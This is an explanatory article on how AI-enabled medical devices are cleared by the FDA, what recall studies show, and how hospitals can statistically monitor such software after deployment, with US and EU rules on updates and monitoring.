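Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device, called the predicate. If the new device's technology differs from the predicate's, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. According to FDA guidance, the law requires clinical data only where the reviewer considers it necessary.

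According to the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, a predicate can be a device sold before May 28, 1976, or one that was itself cleared through the 510(k) route. A new product may therefore depend on a chain of comparisons in which no device was tested in a clinical trial.

eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* sets extra requirements for software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion looks like cancer. The maker has to test the software alone and show that doctors do better with it. The test must include enough cases from important groups, including cases from different types of imaging equipment, to estimate performance in each. The label must list compatible machines, describe situations in which the software may fail, and summarize the test results.

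A manufacturer that follows this rule closely should notice a large difference between two scanner brands. But the rule sets no minimum sensitivity, and 510(k) clearance does not require a prospective study, which would follow patients from the time the software reads their scans. Manufacturers can run the reader test on stored images. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) wrote in February 2026 that prospective trials of such devices remain relatively scarce.

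### Two counts of recalls

In November 2024, Lee and colleagues checked the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Makers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with AI. Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

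The 182 events include repeat counts of the same fault, because Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device. One fault that produced two recall numbers, each covering three devices, would count six times. Early recalls look much rarer when counted by device. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year of clearance, and 8.2% within five years.

Among the recalled devices, those with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for devices tested on retrospective data and 2.0 for those tested prospectively. After adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of any recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation. For example, if 4% of validated devices had a recall, about 10% of the others would have had one.

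Whether the company was publicly traded mattered even more. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. Another possible reason is that the largest of them also sell scanners, which have more parts that can fail.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) asked a similar question but also took into account how long each device had been on the market.

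| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Recalls counted up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices of concern | No reported clinical validation | Missing information on clinical studies |
| Result (95% interval) | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6–4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84–3.52) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups. Ren and colleagues estimate that devices with missing study information are recalled at a 39% higher rate than devices with published studies. The interval includes a ratio of 1, meaning no difference, so their conclusion that missing information goes with more recalls is stronger than the data support. Their statistical model also pulls weak effects towards zero, which is a reasonable precaution with only 43 recalled devices. The two studies don't contradict each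 other, since a doubling of the risk would fit both intervals. Both relied on public information, so a device that appears untested may have had tests that its maker never published.

The later cut-off explains only part of the gap between 60 and 43 recalled devices. At the rates Lee and colleagues found, three more months would add about five. The rest probably comes from the 47 extra devices and from differences in how the two teams matched recalls to products.

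### Why recalls and incident reports are not error rates

A recall starts when somebody notices a fault and the maker acts on it. Everyone expects cancer software to miss some cancers, so a single miss rarely looks like a fault. Suppose a product reads a million mammograms, 8,000 of them from women with cancer. At a sensitivity of 80% it misses 1,600 cancers, and at 70% it misses 2,400. If hospitals report one miss in a thousand, the FDA gets one or two reports in the first case and two or three in the second. Nobody could detect the extra 800 misses from those reports.

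The number of reports also depends on how many hospitals use a product and how carefully they report. The FDA's database doesn't record how many scans each product has analyzed. Lee and colleagues' count leaves out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so a maker that fixes a fault without announcing a recall looks better than a maker that announces one.

Reports can still help identify products that need closer review. Ren and colleagues found that devices flagged by a tool that collects safety reports had about four times the hazard of recall, though the interval runs from 1.01 to 13.10. In August 2026, the patient-safety organization ECRI (2026) expanded its reporting network to collect errors involving AI and called for more data on them.

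### Watching inputs, scores and outcomes

A hospital can know its software's error rate only by measuring it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Monitoring can start with the inputs, because they are available at once. Staff record properties of each image, such as brightness, sharpness and the X-ray machine's software version, and compare recent images with those from a reference period. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the rule for an alarm as

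δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

where P_ref and P_cur describe the reference and current images, δ measures how much they differ, and ε is the limit.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is one measure of the difference. For brightness, staff would calculate the share of images below each brightness level in both periods and take the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 images in each period, a gap of about 6 percentage points is statistically significant at the 5% level, while with 100,000 images about 0.6 points is enough. A large hospital will therefore detect many changes that make no difference to patients, and has to decide how large a change is worth investigating.

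Staff can compare the AI's scores and the share of women it flags in the same way, without waiting for diagnoses. This kind of check exposed the wrong thresholds in London. However, inputs and scores can stay the same even when the link between image and disease changes. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of models that predict kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the real rates.

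Only outcomes can show whether the system makes more mistakes. As biopsy and follow-up results arrive, staff can test whether

M₀ − M₁ > τ

where M₀ is the earlier performance, M₁ the current one and τ the largest fall the hospital will accept. Dolin and colleagues propose checking first for a change in the data, then for a fall in performance, and finally for the group of patients it affects. This saves effort, because diagnoses are expensive to collect. But a test for a changed link between image and disease needs some diagnoses too, so a hospital can't wait for the images to look different before it starts collecting them.

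### How long a change takes to show

The number of cases needed to detect a change from a known rate p₀ to a new rate p₁ is about

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

This gives a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting the change if it has occurred. The last column below is for a hospital that screens 5,000 women a year, with 8 cancers per 1,000.

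| Change | Cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back rate rises from 5% to 10% | 150 screens | 11 days |
| Call-back rate rises from 5% to 6% | about 3,100 screens | 7 to 8 months |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% | 109 cancers (about 13,600 screens) | 2.7 years |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 75% | about 420 cancers (about 52,000 screens) | over 10 years |

To measure sensitivity, the hospital also has to wait two or three years for interval cancers to appear among the last women screened. By then the maker may have replaced the software several times.

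The call-back rate can't substitute for measuring sensitivity. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, the software flags 0.8 fewer women per 1,000 screened, so a call-back rate of 5% becomes 4.92%. Detecting that change would take about 460,000 screens. A monitoring dashboard can therefore look normal while the software misses 50% more cancers than before.

A hospital can get earlier warning if a radiologist reads every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. It can then check within weeks how many of the cancers found by the radiologist were also flagged by the AI. This comparison doesn't reveal cancers that both missed, and a programme that replaces that radiologist with AI can no longer make it.

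### Why repeated checks need a different test

The sample sizes above are for a single test, but a hospital will want to check the results every week. If nothing changes and staff test each week's data separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Running 20 such tests a week, for different machines and groups of women, would produce about one false alarm a week. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each week's separately, slows the build-up of false alarms but does not stop it.

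A sequential test lets staff check the results after every case. To watch for a rise in the call-back rate from 5% to 10%, they start with a total of 1. They multiply it by 2 (0.10/0.05) each time the AI flags a woman, and by about 0.947 (0.90/0.95) each time it doesn't. They investigate if the total reaches 20. If the rate stays at 5%, the chance that the total will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long they keep checking. If the rate is 10% from the start, the total reaches 20 after roughly 160 screens on average, so checking after every case takes hardly longer than a single test.

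This version reacts slowly to a late change, because the total shrinks towards zero during a long period without change and then has to climb back. A CUSUM chart avoids this by resetting the total to 1 whenever it drops below 1. Dolin and colleagues cite a study that used such charts to track the inputs of medical AI. A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes, so the hospital has to set the limit according to how many false alarms its staff can investigate.

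### Products in use

Few published studies compare a commercial product's error rates in use with those its maker reported for clearance, but some recent ones report how products perform in hospitals. Willemink's *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI* describes a December 2025 study in which Chavoshi and colleagues evaluated FDA-cleared software that looks for bleeding in the brain. The study covered 101,944 CT scans from 17 hospitals in one health system.

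The software correctly cleared 97.6% of scans without bleeding. It was less sensitive to small, older or localized bleeds, and it caught only 72.2% of cases among outpatients. It did worst on the cases that radiologists also find hardest, where help would be most useful. Chavoshi and colleagues used radiologists' reports, sorted by a language model, as the correct answers, so a bleed that the radiologist missed would count as absent and the true sensitivity could be even lower.

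A smaller study, which Savage and colleagues published in 2024, tested software from the same vendor on 9,954 scans. Radiologists were right in 99.5% of cases without AI and 99.2% with it, and the AI did not speed up their work. (Willemink's company, Segmed, supplies medical images for AI development, so it gains if hospitals and developers conclude that they need more data.)

Willemink does not compare these results with the maker's clearance figures. Such a comparison could be misleading, because a clearance test may contain many more obvious bleeds than an outpatient clinic sees. A hospital should compare its results with the maker's separately for each type of patient, which is possible only if the maker published its results by patient type.

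### Testing again at every hospital

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals should adopt recurring local validation instead of treating a good result at another hospital as the decisive test. Each hospital would test the system on its own past cases, run it silently on live ones, adjust it if necessary, and repeat the checks for as long as it uses the system.

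Their main example is software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, the electronic patient records company Epic, reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems. Later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Epic then announced that it would adapt a new version to each hospital's patients.

The argument is strongest for systems like this one, which use information about how a hospital delivers care as well as about the patient's body. Mammograms depend less on local practice, but X-ray machines and their settings vary enough that breast screening programmes need local tests too.

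Youssef and colleagues don't estimate what the checks would cost a small hospital. One that screens 5,000 women a year sees about 40 cancers, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 12 percentage points. Narrowing that to 5 points would take six years of screening. The hospital could check its call-back rate and threshold fairly easily, but would still need staff who can extract the data and interpret the results.

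Ten such hospitals together would see 400 cancers a year and could measure the software's overall sensitivity to within 4 percentage points. They would all have to use the same version of the software on similar machines. As in the hiring audits, a pooled figure can also hide a problem at one hospital. Youssef and colleagues also recommend retraining systems on local data, which makes pooling harder because each hospital would then run a different model.

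On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract for national monitoring of how AI devices perform in use. The FDA has authorized more than 1,600 of these devices. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will work with a group of hospitals, analyze 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

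### Rules on updates and monitoring

A maker normally needs a new clearance when it significantly changes its software. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how makers of AI devices can avoid this. The maker includes a plan in its original application that lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would be acceptable. If the FDA agrees, the maker can release those updates without a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A June order (FDA, 2026) created a device category for software that takes measurements from medical images and has such a plan.

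These plans let makers release improvements sooner, and they commit each maker to a test before the result is known. But the maker still runs the test before release, probably on stored images, so the test may not show how the update behaves on a particular hospital's machines. A hospital needs to know the date of every update so it can repeat its own checks.

The FDA has not yet finalized its broader advice on managing AI devices throughout their life. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, reported on the 67-page draft in January 2025. In October 2026 the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

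The European Union requires more monitoring by law. Under its Medical Device Regulation, makers must run a surveillance system for each device and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Makers of most diagnostic software must also update a safety report every year or two. The AI Act also requires makers to collect performance data throughout a high-risk system's life, and requires hospitals to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Like the FDA, the EU allows changes that the maker specified in advance and the certifying body assessed. For medical devices, these parts of the AI Act were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

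### Could monitoring replace review before sale?

In October 2025 the AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Makers would have assessed the risks of each new product themselves and drawn up a plan to monitor it after sale. The idea has some merit, because review before sale can't show how software will perform at every hospital, and the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) review in 2025.

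On April 1, 2026, the FDA denied a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review. Carey summarizes its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. For one type of software, the FDA had put on hold every application it eventually cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with the maker's performance tests or their results. Many of those makers had already had a similar product cleared, so experience had not prevented the problems. The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice if a product got worse. For example, a doctor often can't tell without a biopsy whether software was right to flag a mammogram. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the FDA cited the limits of monitoring after sale.

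The detection times above support the FDA's decision. Suppose a product's sensitivity is 70% instead of the 80% its maker expects, and the hospital screens 5,000 women a year. Detecting the shortfall would take about 4.7 years, which includes collecting enough cancers and waiting two years for the last follow-up results. In that time the software would miss about 19 cancers that it would have caught at 80% sensitivity, and some of those women would depend on a radiologist to find the cancer.
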